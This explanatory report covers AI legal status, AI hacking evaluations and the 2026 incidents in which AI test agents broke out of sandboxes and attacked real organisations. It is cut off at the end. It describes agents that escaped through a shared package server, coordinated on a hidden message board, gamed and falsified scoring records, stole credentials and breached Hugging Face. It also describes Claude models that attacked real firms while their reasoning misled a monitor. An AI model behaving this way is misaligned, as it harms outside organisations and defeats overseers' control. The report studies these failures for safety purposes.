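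Alexander and Simon's plan is only as safe as its storage, because a stored system, unlike a deleted one, can be stolen or restarted. If reviewers never found the system safe, its suspension would last forever, and a court might eventually ask how that differs from deletion. The reviewer also has to be trustworthy. Alexander and Simon suggest a system like Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, but nobody has shown that such a system could do the job. Officials might also hesitate to suspend an AI system that millions of people regarded as a friend, even when the law allowed it. Personhood could make them more reluctant without any change to the law on shutdowns.

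### Once AI systems are far stronger

The argument that legal status does not matter is strongest for a system that could easily defeat every government. A statute calling such a system property would not give anyone control over it, and a legal right to suspend it could not be enforced. Chesterman suggests that the question might then become whether AI systems recognise people, rather than whether people recognise AI systems in law.

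Earlier legal decisions would still have shaped that situation by influencing who owned the chips, which systems could accumulate money, and whether anyone could switch the systems off while the switch still worked. A government that gave AI-run companies all the rights of human-run ones might reach this stage sooner, and one that left AI systems as property might have to contend with a few people who owned the strongest systems.

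The argument also assumes that the law has no influence on what a strong system chooses to do. That would be false if the system's makers had succeeded in training it to obey the law for its own sake. Such a system would let people switch it off if the law gave them that right, and might refuse if the law had made it a person whom nobody could lawfully delete. The content of the law would matter more to it than to any human being, because only its own obedience would hold it to the rules.

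## How well do AI systems break into computer systems in tests?

People can switch off an AI system, or enforce a court order against it, only while they control the computers it runs on. How long they keep that control depends partly on how well AI systems can break into defended computers. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked this ability since 2023, and AI companies and security firms run their own tests. In most of these tests, researchers switch off the model's safeguards and tell it to attack, so the scores measure how well it can break in, not how likely it is to try on its own.

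### What the tests measure and leave out

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag puzzle. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a small system with a weakness, and the model must find the weakness and retrieve the text. Puzzles are easy to mark and sort by difficulty, but each one tests a skill in isolation. Each is also guaranteed to have a solution, whereas a real intruder may spend weeks on a system and find no way in. Models have improved so quickly that puzzle scores soon stop being useful for comparing them. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. OpenAI has since retired its puzzles because the newest models solve nearly all of them.

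Cyber ranges test whether a model can link many steps into one attack, as real intruders do over hours or weeks. In AISI's early, undefended ranges, designers built in at least one route through the network to the goal, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

A third kind of test uses real software, such as browsers and databases. The model may have to find an unknown vulnerability or turn a known one into a working attack. Testers don't plant the flaws, so success shows that the model can defeat software that its developers seriously tried to secure. But testers often supply the program's source code and switch off some of its protections. A real intruder would also have to reach a machine that runs the program, get from there to something valuable and avoid being caught.

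All three kinds of test largely lack active defenders. In a well-run organisation, people and monitoring software look for odd behaviour, disconnect suspicious machines, change passwords and fix the flaw that let the intruder in. A model that does well in these tests might do much worse against a network defended this way.

### The British results

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities to release publicly. The model solved expert-level puzzles 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could complete puzzles at that level before April 2025.

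AISI also tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company and that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. It was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It never finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

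A later version of the same model did better within weeks. AISI reported in May that the newer version had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, at 80% success rather than METR's usual 50%. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes of a human expert's work. In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. At the first rate, task length nearly triples in a year, and at the second it grows almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and in May AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

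Leaving out any one model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The latest horizons are much less certain. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and none longer than 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable, but the results understate what an attacker who paid for more tokens could do.

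Other errors push scores up. In July, AISI reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A model can score well without showing the skill being tested if it reaches the flag by a shortcut the testers overlooked.

### What does "3 of 10" mean to an attacker?

A success rate of 30% sounds low, but a criminal who fails can try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

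P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 83% in five tries and 97% in ten. If each try cost $200, ten would cost $2,000, which is very little compared with the value of a company's secrets. A model that fails most of the time can therefore be nearly as dangerous as one that always succeeds.

The calculation is reasonable for the range AISI tested, because each attempt started afresh on an identical network. But ten attempts are too few to estimate *p* precisely. A score of 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

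The sum is a poor guide to other networks. Every copy of a model has the same gaps in its knowledge, so if one copy can't break into a network, the others may all fail too. If a model could always break into three out of ten companies and never into the other seven, an attacker who picked one company at random would have a 30% chance of breaking in, whether the model tried once or a hundred times.

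noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results from a test of reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one try and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard for it and its tries independent, it would have solved 96% within four. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks showed the same pattern.

A failed try on a live network can also alert its defenders. Suppose defenders have a 50% chance of noticing each failed try and locking the attacker out for good. With *p* still at 0.3, the chance of ever succeeding is 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%, even with unlimited tries. With a 90% chance of detection, it would be about 32%, barely above the 30% for a single try. The attacker could move on to another company, so good detection protects the company that has it much more than it protects companies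 in general.

### Was Mythos overrated?

Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview led some people to suspect that the company was advertising a product. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests, and its release had caused no catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding vulnerabilities from turning a known vulnerability into a working attack, two abilities that the debate had conflated.

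For the second ability, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Part of the dispute came from confusing two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version, which was about equal to it. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy for both models to show the difference.

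The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record in May 2026 was 3.6 times the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for defenders to search their own software, so the increase could reflect more searching as well as a better model. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding vulnerabilities than earlier tools.

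Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities were real, with the clearest advance in building attacks. It thought the model had probably improved at finding flaws by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. The security firm XBOW reached a similar view after a test with ten experts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, but that a GPT-5.5 agent given more time often did as well for less money.

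Anthropic's next models improved more gradually, by the company's own measurements. It rated Mythos 5, released in June, only modestly above Mythos Preview on hacking tasks, and later found that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test the newer model before its release.

A model can become good at hacking without being trained to hack. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as a general-purpose model whose hacking skill probably comes from general improvement. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees the same pattern across the industry, with hacking skill emerging as a by-product of progress in programming and in working without help. If so, companies would find it hard to make a model better at programming without also making it better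 at breaking into computer systems.

### Could it attack well-defended networks?

AISI wrote that it could not say for sure from its April tests whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, because its test ranges had no such defences. Many readers still found the tests reassuring on this point. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* went further than AISI and said they showed that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", meaning networks with extra protections.

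By the summer, OpenAI was finding hardened targets less reassuring. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. The term comes from its Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are. A model is critical if it meets either of two conditions:

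- It can find unknown vulnerabilities of every level of severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

"Cannot rule out" meant that the early results were too strong to dismiss, but testing had not finished. On 1 September, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with extra safeguards and limits on who could use its advanced hacking skills.

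This judgement delayed OpenAI's work, although a company might also gain publicity from calling its product dangerously capable. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test in July. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then tightened isolation and monitoring because of the suspected critical level, and many Astra projects stayed on hold until they met the new rules. Its largest planned training run did not restart until 28 August.

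OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI warns that the model's memory of published flaws may have inflated the score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then succeeded with a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws published after Astra's training data ended. On that version, Astra scored 39% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, according to noze.

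OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory, without any hints. It produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the released product. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

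*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, is more reserved. It describes 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both reports can be right, because "hardened" covers a wide range of protection. But OpenAI's first condition requires success against *many* hardened critical systems, and the company's published account describes only two such targets in detail. The second condition, about a complete attack on a hardened target, got a stronger test in December.

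### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The range simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate networks for its office, administrators and laboratory. The protections include encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and software that blocks suspicious programs. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted route for an attacker to follow. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy.

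Two did, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December. The models had to gain administrative control of the laboratory's network, with no human help:

| Model | Successful runs | Typical time per run | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

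The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An attacker with results like these would hardly need to retry. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate had been 75%, it would have succeeded twelve times in a row only about 3% of the time. The jump from no successes to all successes also shows that a range can abruptly go from too hard to too easy.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that made the attack easier than it would be outside the laboratory. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and switched off a Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation. The machines also lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own computers, while most organisations now rely on cloud services. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so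 the test began as if an intruder had already got past the outer defences. The models still had no login details, as Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Some differences made the test harder for the models. Real companies have old machines that nobody updates and staff who make mistakes, and Zero Energy had neither. The NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI also expects that the models could do better with a larger budget, better tools or human guidance.

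The disabled safeguards matter a great deal today because the public cannot use GPT-6.2 Astra that way. They would matter less if an equally capable open-weight model appeared, because anyone running their own copy could remove its safeguards. In the summer, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, open-weight models would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that the gap does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps.

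Above all, Zero Energy had no security team. Software blocked some suspicious programs automatically, but nobody investigated alarms or disconnected machines during attacks that typically lasted 15 hours or more. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

Irregular's tests give a hint of how models might do against active defenders. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate on long attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%, but on tasks that test evasion it rose only from 51% to 52%. This is a small set of tasks, and the models may improve at evasion later, as they have at other tasks. In April, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which would measure how much an active defender reduces a model's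 chances of success.

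## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI had put them in a sandbox, but they got out, reached the internet and attacked the company to try to pass the test. Nobody had told them to do this, so the attack is evidence about what AI agents are inclined to do as well as what they can do. Hugging Face also had its own security staff, which AISI's test ranges lack.

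### The test

The test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), has 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. In each task, the agent gets a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn the flaw into a working attack on a copy of the software. It proves success by retrieving a flag. A second AI model then reads the record of the attempt and fails any agent that got the flag without using the intended flaw. In May, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks with a two-hour limit on each.

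Some of the tasks have no solution, because a flaw that crashes a program does not always let an attacker control it. The test's creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40% are impossible, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the incident for that report.

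As in most such tests, OpenAI switched off the models' safeguards. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software from a package server that all the sandboxes shared. This server ran inside OpenAI, fetched programs from the internet and kept copies.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available in a version with safeguards.

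### Two months of warnings

The trouble began during training. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to get to the internet through the package server and failed. Later events, as OpenAI reconstructed them, were more serious:

| Date | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | One left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Others found it and added notes of their own. | No known response |
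| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server, partly by sharing advice in these notes. | Around this time, a team noticed the notes and the internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. | A monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made the server crash. | Security staff discovered the takeover and shut the server down. |

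OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the known route to administrator control and told the software's maker about the flaw. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By then, staff had seen the agents' message board at least twice, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the July crash did not know of it or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

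The rebuild erased the agents' messages, but the research model kept what it had learned. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open.

### How the agents got out

On 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server. That evening one agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841, concluded that its task was impossible because the program it had to attack discarded the output of its faulty part. It had noticed other agents using the package server, so it left a request for ideas where they would see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

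Within four hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report. Any agent could then produce the right answer to its task without attacking anything. But agents had read the ExploitGym paper online and expected a second model to check their methods, so they set out to make a cheat look like an honest solution.

The agents were wrong about the check. OpenAI's version of the test graded only the flag, so an agent could have scored full marks by submitting it. Nothing the agents did afterwards, including the attack on Hugging Face, could have improved their scores.

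An agent that the investigators call PHASEONE[big], which had the same impossible task but a much larger budget, directed much of the work, sending about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents tried to swap the programs they had to attack for easier ones, while others studied how the scoring worked. Several agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but teach the others something. One hesitated because it had a lot of budget left, but agreed after other agents urged it to sacrifice itself.

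Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. But agents also ignored requests to pause, overwrote one another's work and sometimes posted under the wrong name. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

### The break-in

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face access credentials that users had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential information when they processed it. By the afternoon another agent could run its own commands on those servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack, and about 700 took part in total.

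The agents used credentials they found on each machine to reach others. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of linked computers). They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private collections of source code, and took credentials for cloud accounts, the company's internal network and its staff messaging system. They also copied private data, including a 731-megabyte file from CyberGym, a related hacking test. They proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but it never took effect.

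At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the attack's main coordinators. The investigators do not know why, but suspect that an outside process ended their runs. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. About 58 hours passed between the first leak of confidential data and the last recorded action. The lockout is weak evidence of how well a security team can expel a large group of agents, because most of the attackers had already stopped.

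Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the intruders' actions, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious while mapping out what it could do.

### How did OpenAI find out?

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion. The company had detected the attack partly with its own AI tools, but it did not know whose model was responsible. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

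Meanwhile, agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own research network. An alarm about the package server went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents took administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm.

On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already cancelled two of them while responding to the break-in. This is how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July, more than a week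 after the intrusion had peaked.

### Which defences failed?

OpenAI's isolation failed because the sandboxes blocked direct internet connections but relied on a shared server that was connected. The server's software contained zero-day vulnerabilities, and until the July rebuild many agents used the same login for it. A defence that treats each agent as a separate intruder is weak when agents can leave things for one another in a place they all use.

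Hugging Face processed strangers' datasets on machines that an attacker could take over through a dataset, and those machines held credentials that gave access to other systems. The attackers also relied on credentials that users had left public, so people outside both companies were partly at fault.

OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July, but the people who answered them did not see what the events had in common. The company also has monitors that check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for misbehaviour, but these were not running on the tests involved. OpenAI says the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

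Some limits on the agents' access held. Hugging Face's systems blocked a GPT-5.6 Sol agent from everything beyond the one server its stolen credential covered. Agents also took over a customer's program at the cloud company Modal but did not get from there into Modal's own platform.

### Why Hugging Face?

At first both companies believed that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and that most were looking for information about the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer in their reasoning, and 89 showed interest in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model labeled the primary motive as understanding the scorer for about 60% of these agents and as finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not check these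 labels in detail. The agents' existing ability to produce the answers is better evidence of their main motive.

The same analysis found that 66 of the 100 also sought shared infrastructure or credentials more generally, and that 21 aimed to help other agents or the group. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that it had plenty of budget left and could "help broader ecosystem". Agents routinely gave away access they had gained, even when this did not help with their own tasks.

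This resembles what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. The agents' goal was only to pass a test, yet they came to seek access and credentials that would have been useful for almost any goal. But once PHASEONE[big] found no sign that Hugging Face's systems could help replace its target program, it appeared to lose interest.

The agents also falsified small parts of their own records in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, apparently to test ways of fooling the scorer.

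### Did the agents know it was unauthorised?

The agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw, and the investigators found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that it should not harm outside systems without permission. When a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as authorisation, although the other agent had no more authority than it did.

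Other agents refused. One saw on the board that agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A second agent, which was itself taking part in the break-in, vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first obeyed.

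Of 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, more than 90% took part in it. None of the agents in the transcripts tried to alert a human. Between three and six considered it but dropped the idea because it was not their task or they saw no easy way to do it.

These figures describe only the agents that used the message board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so if there were 20,000, the 1,200 on the board made up 6%. The other 94% did not all face the same choice, since many had solvable tasks or budgets too small to go looking. The evidence therefore shows that agents that came across the attack under these conditions nearly always joined it, but not how often agents would join under other conditions.

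### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns in the agents' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and taking on goals from other agents. OpenAI also blames missing safeguards and its own slow escalation of early warnings.

Training had strengthened the reward hacking. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools had no way to set one. It gained full control of the computer it was using and changed the time directly. Rewards like these make the same behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found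 that such probing and the sharing of data without permission had both increased as the run went on.

The agents may have hunted for credentials because they reasoned that access is useful for many purposes, or because training had given them a habit of seeking it whenever they got stuck. Both reasons probably contributed. The difference matters for prevention, because engineers can stop rewarding a habit, but a system that works out for itself that access is useful could behave the same way even after better training.

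Impossible tasks set the agents looking. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Per task, an unsolved one was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Running time may explain part of this gap. An agent that cannot solve its task keeps running, and OpenAI found that agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board. Some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than the company's products allow. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

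OpenAI's products also have protections that the test lacked, including instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model attacks surrounding infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's instructions and software set-up could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100. The reviewing model, run on records from the incident, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

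The hundredfold fall is good evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on conditions, and it counts against the idea that these models will attack other systems whatever people tell them. But OpenAI describes some of these experiments as preliminary, and it does not give the starting rate or name the model it tested. The company stopped running the research model on 25 July, so the figure may come from a different model.

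Even if agents were a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in production than in tests, there might still be many incidents at this scale. If 10% of 20,000 agents would attack under test conditions and 0.1% would under production conditions, 20 would attack in production instead of 2,000. A single agent's request for help started the main message board, and many others joined because they found an attack already under way.

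### How far can the outside inquiry be trusted?

METR and Redwood's inquiry is the main independent check on OpenAI's account. OpenAI first offered the investigators two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the first set of transcripts they saw, and at the second visit they still had only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. By the third they had more than 90%. Each return visit led them to revise the report substantially.

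OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The period left out the spring warnings and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how well the safeguards worked. The claims about training and the hundredfold fall therefore depend on OpenAI's own account. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

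OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, apart from the cases they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their findings.

The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read in six days. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis and checked samples of its work. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

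## What did AI agents do in the other break-ins of 2026?

OpenAI's admission on 21 July prompted other developers to check their own records. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three break-ins at real organisations, which it disclosed on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). AISI, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases, and journalists have reported others in which nobody had asked the agents to hack anything.

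### Anthropic's four incidents

All of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, the security firm that also tested GPT-6 Astra. In each exercise, the model had to find a flag in the systems of a made-up company. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. Neither firm knew that a configuration mistake had left internet access open. Anthropic had also switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, though the models kept their ordinary safety training. Once a model got online, only its own judgement could keep it out of other people's computers.

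Four runs of one exercise did the most damage. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with its intended target, a fictional company, and then came across a real company with nearly the same name. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. In all four runs, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

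Anthropic tested what influenced Opus 4.7's behaviour by restarting it partway through recorded runs and changing what it saw. Extra evidence that the target company was real made no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model acted against the site from 69% to 23%, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero. The model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. When asked directly, it said 75% of the time that it was authorised, but when asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had.

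Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later reasoned that the internet it could see was a simulation, and it kept to that conclusion even while looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which an exercise would be unlikely to require. In July, Anthropic accepted the model's explanation and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment.

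In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they took 79% of it as a sign that the systems were real. During the run, the model had done so about 1% of the time. In replays, stronger signs that the systems were real changed what the model wrote but hardly changed what it did. Only stating outright that a server was on the public internet ended the upload, and in 22% of those replays the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reminding the model which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came just before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier.

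It is unclear whether Mythos 5 believed its own account. Tools that read a model's internal activity found hints of doubts that Mythos 5 never wrote down, but Anthropic considers that evidence weak. The account did mislead one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in this run because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

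An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, gave the most encouraging result. Its target shut down on schedule after 24 hours, and the model searched for it online. It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into a real company's systems. Much later it recognised the company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic thought this might mean more advanced models respond better.

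The replays made that less likely. When researchers restarted the model just before it stopped, it backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, the chance that it was still attacking after *n* stretches would be

(1 − 0.055)^n

This falls to about one half after 12 stretches, or 120 actions. But if whatever made the model continue once would make it continue again, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth. A simple change to the instructions worked much better. When they offered a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model gave up in every replay soon after it lost its target.

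The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that Anthropic did not detect it until August because its first search had overlooked a set of runs. The model had accidentally cut itself off from its target, which made the task impossible. It tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the set-up prevented it. It then entered an outside party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise, and read one person's private information. It continued until it had used up its token budget.

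The filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked the three incidents announced in July. This is only limited reassurance, because the filters react to the instruction to hack and would have ended the exercises near the start. When the filters judged only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of steps. A separate safeguard, which reviews each action an agent proposes during ordinary programming work, would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

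### Google and Meta

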